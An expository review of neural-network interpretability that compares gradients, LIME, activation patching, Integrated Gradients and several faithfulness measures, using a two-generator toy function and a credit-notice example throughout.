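# Faithful explanation of neural networks without local linear approximation

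## Neural networks, explanations and the open problem

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts the parameters on example after example until the outputs are good enough. The finished function may recognise objects in photographs or continue a sentence, but it comes with no explanation of how it does so. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms the network ends up with.

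Interpretability research tries to supply the missing account. Much of it relies on local linear approximation, a technique that takes little computation. It approximates the network near a single input with a linear function and reports that function's coefficients as the explanation. Other methods remove parts of the input, search for groups of features that are enough on their own to determine the output, or analyze the network's internal components. Explanations from all these methods should be faithful, which means roughly that they correctly describe what the network does, whether or not people find them convincing.

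### What a network computes

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has a sum of 5 and an output of 5 for inputs of 3 and 1. For inputs of 1 and 3, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and a chain of layers makes a network. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations.

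A neural network without nonlinear steps would need little explanation, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which one extra unit of an input always changes the output by the same amount. With nonlinear steps, the effect of an extra unit depends on the input's current value and on the values of the other inputs.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that adds two further nonlinear steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the computation. The model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Ordinary layers of neurons work on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a relevance score for each pair of positions and then applies the softmax function,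 which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, raising one score lowers every other weight, even if the other scores stay the same.

The other addition is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at a position to a standard size, so the effect of each number depends on all the others. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it is well approximated by a linear rescaling plus a constant. This is also a small local linear approximation, and it is already part of the usual description of the model. Finally, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

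### The gradient

Change one input by a tiny amount, hold the others still, and divide the change in the output by the change in the input. As the change shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives, one for each input. It yields a prediction for any small change d = (d1, …, dn):

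f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g1·d1 + … + gn·dn

where g1 to gn are the entries of the gradient at x. Mathematicians call this a first-order approximation, because it uses the slope of the function and ignores its curvature. For the function x² at x = 3 the slope is 6. The formula predicts 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. At x = 0 it predicts −9, and the true value is 0.

Gradients are popular because they take little computation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation attribution methods need. One forward run of the network and one backward pass, the same procedure used in training, give the sensitivity of the output to every input at once, though some gradient methods need a few such passes. Altering the inputs one at a time takes at least one run per input, or at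 least 50,000 runs for a picture of 50,000 pixels. The LIME method fits a simple linear model instead, using the outputs it records after altering the input in many ways.

### What an explanation can be about

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, a list of scores for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

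Features are parts of the input, such as pixels, tokens or the columns of a table. Components are parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads or the outputs of whole layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers who score features and researchers who score components use the same techniques under different names, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. If they are right, a weakness in one of these techniques affects both kinds of score. The scores still measure different things. A high score for the word "France" in a prompt indicates that the word influenced the answer, but not which parts of the network carried that influence or how they changed it.

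A score also needs a baseline, the reference value or input that stands for a feature being absent, and choosing one takes judgement. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates, including all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used zeros, the background colour. For DNA, which has no blank letter, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

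Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and these assumptions visibly affect the explanations. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Explanations also differ in scope. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made one particular decision, as an attribution for a single photograph does, from explaining how it solves a general class of problems. Their example of the second is a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), which turned out to use a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. Explaining how a model solves a class of problems does not necessarily explain its individual decisions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding by Miller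 and colleagues about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. A circuit can match the network well on average over a task and still be a poor guide to what the network does on any single input.

### Removing a part, or swapping it

The direct way to learn what part of a network does is to interfere with it. Ablation removes a feature or component by setting it to a neutral value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe two common values for a component, zero and its average activation over a dataset. They consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

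Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input, reruns the later layers and measures the change in the output. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the model on the Italy prompt and saves its activations, then runs the France prompt but overwrites the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved one. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries some of the information that separates the two prompts.

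Barez and colleagues quantify the patch's effect by taking some measure M of the output and subtracting its value in the patched run from its value in the original run. For example, M could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If M is 4 in the untouched France run and 1 after the patch, the head's score is 3. If M stayed at 4, the score would be 0, which would suggest that the head does not matter for this logit difference, though that interpretation needs care.

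Patching is more selective than ablation. A head in the middle of the network may carry the information that the text is English, that the answer should be a city, and that the country is France. Ablating the head disturbs all of this information. Patching from the Italy prompt changes only what differs between the prompts, so it cannot show which components hold the information that the answer is a city, since that is true of both. Patching requires one run of the network for every component tested. This takes too much compute in a large model with very many components, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the result of each patch from a gradient.

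### The main generator and the backup

A function of two inputs is enough to show that "which part mattered?" can be a hard question even when nothing is hidden:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

The function f can be read as the power received by a machine that runs on one unit. The machine has a main generator, x1, and a backup generator, x2, and either can supply the full unit. An input of 1 means the generator is on, and 0 means it is off. The power received never exceeds one unit, because that is all the machine can use. The input to explain is (1, 1), with both generators on, and the baseline is (0, 0), with both off.

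| Main generator (x1) | Backup generator (x2) | Power received (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

This function is a tiny neural network. It equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which takes one hidden neuron with weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, followed by another weighted sum. Shrikumar and colleagues drew a two-input network that behaves the same way at (1, 1).

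Large networks contain similar arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in language models. These attention heads do not normally perform a task, but they take over part of it when a researcher ablates the heads that do, which makes the original heads look less important than they are.

Switching off either the main generator or the backup alone changes nothing, but switching off both stops the machine. The table already lists every result that switching generators on and off could produce, so no further experiment of that kind will settle which generator mattered. The open problem is to decide what "mattered" should mean.

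### The open problem

After dividing a network into components, researchers need to describe what makes each one activate, and Sharkey and colleagues locate the difficulty at this stage of reverse engineering. Collecting inputs that strongly activate a component reveals only correlations, so researchers need attribution methods to identify causes. Both main families of these methods have problems, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Many gradient-based methods identify only a first-order approximation of the ideal attribution, and the approximation is sometimes poor. Methods that perturb the input or the activations can push the model off its training distribution and elicit unusual behaviour. A photograph with a grey square pasted over it is off-distribution, as is a set of activations with one head set to zero. The network's response to either may have little to do with how it handles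 ordinary inputs. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that efficient and accurate attribution "remains an open problem".

Mistakes here can be harmful because a wrong explanation looks just like a right one. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of this research, because a safety team that examines part of a model and finds no mechanism for deception may declare the model safe when the mechanism is in the part nobody examined. The team would have been better off knowing that it couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

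Sharkey and colleagues break the problem into three questions.

- **Can attribution methods capture higher-order effects?** These are the effects that a slope leaves out, including curvature and the joint action of several parts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) takes up this question for attribution patching. It defines the error as the true effect of a patch minus the gradient's estimate, derives a score that flags unreliable estimates, and adds a second-order correction.
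- **Can perturbations keep the model on its training distribution?** Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between two natural prompts partly because it tends to disturb the model less than ablation does. The evidence on how much this matters is thinner than one would like. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), with experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, offers what it calls "tentative evidence" that some ways of corrupting a prompt lead to off-distribution behaviour, and leaves a closer examination to future work.
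- **Can hybrid methods combine the strengths of different approaches without inheriting their weaknesses?** One simple combination is already in use. Researchers run attribution patching over the whole network to draw up a shortlist, then test the shortlisted components with real interventions. The weak point is the first step, since a component that the gradient wrongly scores near zero never reaches the second.

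None of the three has a settled answer. A year later, Barez and colleagues still list reliance on a first-order approximation as the main limitation of fast gradient-based circuit discovery in their survey, and note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

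## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Faithfulness is meant to be the standard of correctness for choosing between methods that explain the same prediction differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". Few people object to this definition, but it is hard to turn into a test. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing models and finds no consistent formal definition of faithfulness behind them. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

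### Convincing, accurate and stable explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how plausibility differs from faithfulness. A complete copy of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. At the other extreme, a researcher could ask people which features they would use to make the prediction and present their answers as the explanation, which people would find entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

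An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text played no special part in the prediction. For this reason they advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness at all. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of that forecast.

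Faithfulness also differs from the accuracy of the model. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction describes how the model went wrong, and may look absurd. If an explanation indicates that a model classifies film reviews by the words "the" and "a", then either the explanation is wrong or the model relies on those words. Comparing the explanation with evidence people marked in the text cannot show which is true, because people mark what the model should have used.

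An explanation can be stable without being faithful. Many researchers assume that if a model treats two similar inputs alike, their explanations should be alike too. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures the largest change in an explanation within a small neighbourhood of the input. An explanation that gives every input the same scores gets the best possible result on this measure, but it carries no information about any of them. The paper also finds that moderate smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful. But a model's behaviour may change abruptly at a threshold, and a faithful explanation should change abruptly there too.

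### What a model does and how it does it

Describing what a model does can mean describing its outputs or how it computes them. Consider two programs for the generator function, min(1, x1 + x2). Program A adds the two inputs and caps the total at 1. Program B takes as much power as it can use from the main generator, calculates the shortfall, and draws at most that amount from the backup. The two programs return the same number whenever both inputs are zero or more.

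With both generators on, program A computes 1 + 1 = 2 and caps the result at 1, treating the generators alike. Program B takes 1 from the main generator, finds a shortfall of 0 and draws nothing from the backup. An explanation that gives the main generator all the credit is therefore correct about the steps of program B but not those of program A. Switching the generators on and off can't reveal this difference, because both programs always give the same output, so one has to examine the steps inside each program.

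*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on some distribution of inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) allows the match to be within a tolerance. An explanation detailed enough to reconstruct every part of the model also reproduces the model's overall behaviour. But an explanation can reproduce the overall behaviour without reconstructing every part, as programs A and B show.

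Some tests of explanation methods ignore this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature relies on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list through different steps.

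Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Earlier work had found one algorithm, the Clock, in networks trained on clock arithmetic (modular addition). *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) finds that networks of similar structure favour a different one, the Pizza, and that the choice between them depends on the network's width and the strength of its attention. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical result for reconstructing a number from its remainders. So whether two networks share a mechanism depends partly on how detailed the description is.

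Even a single network may not have one correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The usual tests therefore do not identify a unique explanation, although one may exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure.

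Behaviour is easier to check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer tries to guess the model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the explanation is faithful, observers who have seen it should guess better than those who have not. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle both images and text. The researchers ask a model what it would answer if, say, the image were missing, then remove the image and compare its actual answer with its prediction. They make no claim about the model's internal computation, and they acknowledge an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests establish only that a model is consistent with itself.

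Eshbaugh (2025) objects in *Faithful to What?* that an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still miss what the model learned. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then a linear model to imitate the network. He scored each comparison with R², the share of variation a prediction accounts for.

| Model | Compared with | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
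| Linear model trained on the costs | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear imitation of the network | The network's outputs | 0.92 |
| Linear imitation of the network | Actual costs | 0.67 |

The imitation agreed well with the network but predicted costs worse than a linear regression, so it had lost whatever made the network worth using. Some of this is expected, since a regression fitted directly to the costs is the best linear predictor on the data it was fitted to. In a second experiment, on California house prices, the imitation matched the network about equally well in the middle of the income range and at the top (an R² of about 0.65), but it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle and more accurately at the top.

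None of this makes the imitation unfaithful, because faithfulness concerns the model, not insurance costs or house prices. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the related point that an explanation may correctly identify which feature a model relies on without showing that the feature matters in the world. But Eshbaugh's result counts against treating high average agreement as a sign that an explanation has captured what is distinctive about a network, since the missing 8% may be the part one wanted to understand.

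### Three ways to measure faithfulness

Most behavioural measures of faithfulness change the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation predicts. Here, f(x) is the score the model gives, for the input x, to the output being explained.

Yeh and colleagues designed infidelity for lists of scores. Let φ = (φ1, …, φn) be the scores and I = (I1, …, In) the amounts subtracted from the features. Then

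infidelity(φ) = average over I of (φ1·I1 + … + φn·In − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The sum is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets hold the actual drop. Lower is better.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, work with a selected set of words R instead:

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

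A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected words nearly reproduce the original output on their own. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the output falls when those words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues offer these measures as a starting point and do not claim they are the best.

For the generators, both on and with "off" as the baseline, the two measures give:

| Set R | Output with only R on | Sufficiency (low is better) | Output with R off | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
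|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that names only the main generator gets a perfect score for sufficiency and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. One that names both generators gets a perfect score on both measures. But naming every feature always gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so comparing scores is informative only between sets of features of similar size.

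Infidelity depends on which changes one averages over. Take three candidate lists of scores, and remove the generators either one at a time or both together:

| Scores (φ1, φ2) | Infidelity, removed singly | Infidelity, removed together |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 |

Removing one generator doesn't reduce the power. Scores of zero predict this exactly, while scores of 0.5 predict a drop of 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Removing both generators cuts the power by one unit. Scores of 0.5 predict that drop exactly, while scores of zero predict no drop. No pair of scores predicts all three removals exactly. If the removals count equally, the pair with the lowest total squared error is (1/3, 1/3), which is off by 1/3 for each removal.

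Yeh and colleagues show that this dependence is general. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the list with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. If the changes remove whole features one at a time, that list contains the measured effect of each removal. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a function of four on-off features that outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each a list of feature scores. They compute infidelity from single removals and the other two measures from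 each list's two highest-scoring features.

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each list is better on one measure. The first gives the effects of single removals exactly, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Feature 1 has a large effect in combination with the other features but little with only feature 2. The function is not especially strange, since switching a feature on never lowers the output. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often.

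To locate the source of the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write every measure in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score. The distribution ν determines which comparisons ω to make, meaning which altered inputs to try. The rule ℓ determines what counts as a favourable response from the model. The rule A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight published measures this way, including these four:

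| Measure | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after a chosen change | Output moves by the amount the scores predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by a baseline | Larger drops go with larger summed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Output falls | Single comparison |
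| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high | Single comparison |

They conclude that faithfulness is a single relation that is only partly specified. All eight measures test whether a claim about the model is correct, but the explanation doesn't specify what the claim is. A highlighted phrase could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction". Comprehensiveness tests the first reading, and sufficiency tests the second.

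The argument is persuasive for these eight measures, but the choice of measures favors it. The functional includes only measures computed from the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so programs A and B would always receive the same marks. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone might instead require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation. That would be a rival idea of faithfulness, so specifying the details of a shared idea would not resolve the dispute.

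### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, interprets this rule as requiring reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the regulator thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

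Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons given in a notice in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and switches the applicant's factors to the reference values one at a time. It averages each factor's effect over all possible orders to get the factor's Shapley value, and the notice names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, and ask whether the purpose of a notice justifies the choices made in defining that version.

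They think it can justify the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant qualify next time. Both aims favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The bank's method allows this comparison, but its worked example uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

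The Shapley value's treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to short history and heavy use, so a notice that gives the two largest reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either short history or heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

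Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get a score of zero. The generator function has the same structure, with running generators in place of bad factors. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve this problem, and it is hard to see how the regulation could, since it requires accurate reasons but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect among factors.

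### Purpose or a formal condition

If an explanation's purpose has to determine how we measure its faithfulness, then faithfulness may mean one thing for a credit notice and another for an engineer looking for a fault. A developer could then pick whichever measure makes the product look best. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish and justify their choices, which makes this harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

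Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, written at the company Guide Labs, prefer a fixed condition with two parts. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

|actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

An intervention is valid only if the model was trained to handle that kind of change, such as hiding a word from a model trained on text with hidden words. Otherwise, the measured change may reflect only the model's response to an off-distribution input. This requirement improves on the three formulas above, which don't account for whether the model can handle the altered input.

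A drawback of this condition is that many existing models fail it regardless of the explanation. An auditor who receives a finished credit model usually cannot retrain it, and replacing some of an applicant's details with another person's may produce a combination the model was never trained on. Models trained to be explainable still need testing. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and would test such models in the same way as any other.

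The fixed condition also depends on the explanation's purpose more than it first appears to, because Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions and a chosen tolerance. Suppose a network computing the generator function had been trained on every combination of generators, so that all the removals are valid. Scores of (0, 0) would then be perfectly faithful if the family contained only single removals, but they would be off by a full unit for the joint removal. If the family included all three removals, no pair of scores would meet a tolerance below 1/3.

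So the two positions are largely compatible. Validity can rule out comparisons that reveal little about the model, but which of the remaining comparisons matter and how much error is acceptable depend on what the explanation is used for. Jacovi and Goldberg argued similarly in 2020, calling strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asking for degrees of faithfulness that could vary by model, task and even region of the input space.

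## Local linear approximation: where it fails and how far it can be corrected

A local linear approximation replaces a network f, near one input x, with a linear function:

g(x + d) = c + w1·d1 + … + wn·dn

Here d is the change to the input, c is a constant, and the coefficients w1 to wn are the explanation. Because g is linear, it predicts that doubling a change doubles its effect, and that changing two features together has the sum of their separate effects. Both predictions are often wrong for neural networks. The size of the error depends on how large the change is and how nonlinear the network is over that change.

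### Three ways to choose the coefficients

The simplest choice is the gradient, which matches the slope of f at x. In the generator example, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), the machine at (1, 1) already has more power than it can use. Weakening either generator slightly makes no difference, so both slopes are 0. The gradient therefore predicts that switching both generators off changes nothing, but the power falls by 1. At (0, 0) the gradient overestimates the change. Both slopes are 1, so it predicts that switching both generators on adds 2 units, but the true rise is 1.

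LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It makes altered copies of the input by switching features off, for example by painting over patches of an image, and records the network's output for each copy. It then looks for the linear function that best matches those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, write the quantity to minimise as

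sum over copies z of exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weights fall off.

In the generator example, changing the bandwidth σ can give each generator any score between 0 and 0.5, even though the function and the input stay the same. Let D² be the number of generators switched off, and let q = exp(−1/σ²) be the weight of a copy with one generator off. Fitting all four on-off combinations gives each generator a score of q/(1 + q). This score is almost 0.5 when σ is very large, 0.27 when σ = 1, and 0.14 when σ = 0.75, and it approaches 0 as σ shrinks.

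Gaudel and colleagues saw similar instability in a wine classifier. LIME's tabular version sets σ to 0.75 without a stated reason. Raising σ to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 turned every score to zero, because almost all the weight fell on the original input, leaving too little on the copies to fit a slope. Their version of LIME draws copies at distances comparable to σ and weights them equally, so its scores approach the gradient as σ shrinks. This prevents the weighting failure, but the scores at (1, 1) still go to zero. The method also requires inputs that can vary continuously, so it cannot be used on text.

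The third method, attribution patching, applies the gradient inside the network. Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, a + δ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and M the chosen measure of the output, as before.

True effect of the patch: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Estimate: Δ̂ = (gradient of M at a) · δ

In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda introduced the technique and explained that it is fast because a single backward pass computes the gradients for every component.

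Suppose an attention head gives two words scores of 10 and 0, so that softmax puts a weight of 0.99995 on the first. Replacing the 10 with a 0 lowers this weight to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the fall is about 0.0005, a thousandth of the true one. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. The first, as in this example, occurs when the slope is measured where the function is nearly flat, but the patch moves the input out of that region. The second occurs when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide the component.

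### A neighbourhood and a loss

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods, despite their different origins, all fit a linear function to the network around the input. They differ in which altered inputs they consider (the neighbourhood) and in what the linear function has to match (the loss).

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function matches |
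|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features on or off, nearer copies weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features on or off, with weights from game theory | Outputs |
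| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

"Local" is used loosely here, since several of these neighbourhoods extend as far as removing a feature. Two widely used methods, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, do not fit the framework.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network and the closest linear function. In the generator example, the best linear function for all four on-off settings is 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which is off by 0.25 at every setting. A linear function that does better at one setting does worse at another. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood.

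The theorem helps explain why methods disagree, but it doesn't determine which neighbourhood to use. To choose one, Han and colleagues propose a sanity check that if the network is linear, the explanation should recover it. This check favours methods that report slopes over methods that report contributions relative to a baseline. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the gradient is 2 and passes, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6 and fails, even though 6 is exactly how much x adds compared with zero.

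Their case against on-off methods for continuous inputs is stronger. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so switching x off at x = 1 doesn't change the output. LIME would give x a score of zero, even though the slope at x = 1 is about −3.14.

### Exact inside a region

In many networks the gradient is exactly right for some distance around the input. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. At any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once one knows which neurons are on, the layers before the final softmax reduce to a single weighted sum, whose coefficients one can compute directly. This formula holds as long as no neuron's sum crosses zero. Each neuron's condition is a linear inequality, so the inputs that share a formula form a convex region with flat sides.

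A network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2^N on-off patterns. Chu and colleagues trained one with 22 hidden neurons on points in a plane, which allows about 4.2 million patterns, but the 20,000 training points fell into only 266 regions. They also trained networks to tell ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. On a sample of 600 test images per task, the regional formulas reproduced the networks' outputs exactly, as proved. LIME's linear functions were somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities they predicted fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

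This exactness holds only within the region. The generator function has two regions, on either side of the line x1 + x2 = 1. The input (1, 1) is in the flat one, where the formula is f = 1 and both coefficients are 0. Switching off one generator moves the input to the line, and switching off both moves it across, into the region where f = x1 + x2. The first formula can't be used to derive the second. The second derivatives at (1, 1) are also zero, so a correction based on the curvature there changes nothing.

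Chu and colleagues suggest reporting the region's boundaries along with its coefficients. For the generators, this would add the missing fact that the answer changes once the total drops below 1. But every neuron in the network can contribute a boundary, so there are soon too many to read. Typical transformers have no exactly linear regions, because they use softmax and smooth activation functions.

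### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on a single slope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and average the slope along the way:

score of feature i = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

For the generators, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). Both slopes are 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5 and each generator scores 0.5. A program approximates the integral with a finite number of points. Ten points evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95 give five slopes of 1 and five of 0, which also average 0.5.

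The two scores add up to 1, which is the power gained between the baseline and the input. This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any path, but the individual scores depend on the path. The scores are (1, 0) if the main generator comes on first and (0, 1) if the backup does.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows that when the end points are fixed, changing the path can only move credit between features, and only when features interact. If the network were a sum of functions of single features, every path would give the same scores. The axioms used to defend the straight line offer little help in choosing a path. Its defenders often cite proofs that it alone satisfies them, but Sarpong and Commey observe that each proof fixes the class of attribution methods and the path in advance.

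In practice, the straight line from a black image passes through unnaturally dark pictures, where the classifier's slopes may mean little. Several groups have used image-generating models to find curved paths through more natural images. Kavak and Wachinger replaced such paths from two generative models with straight lines between the same end points. For one, a diffusion model, the straight paths did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other model, they did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the rest.

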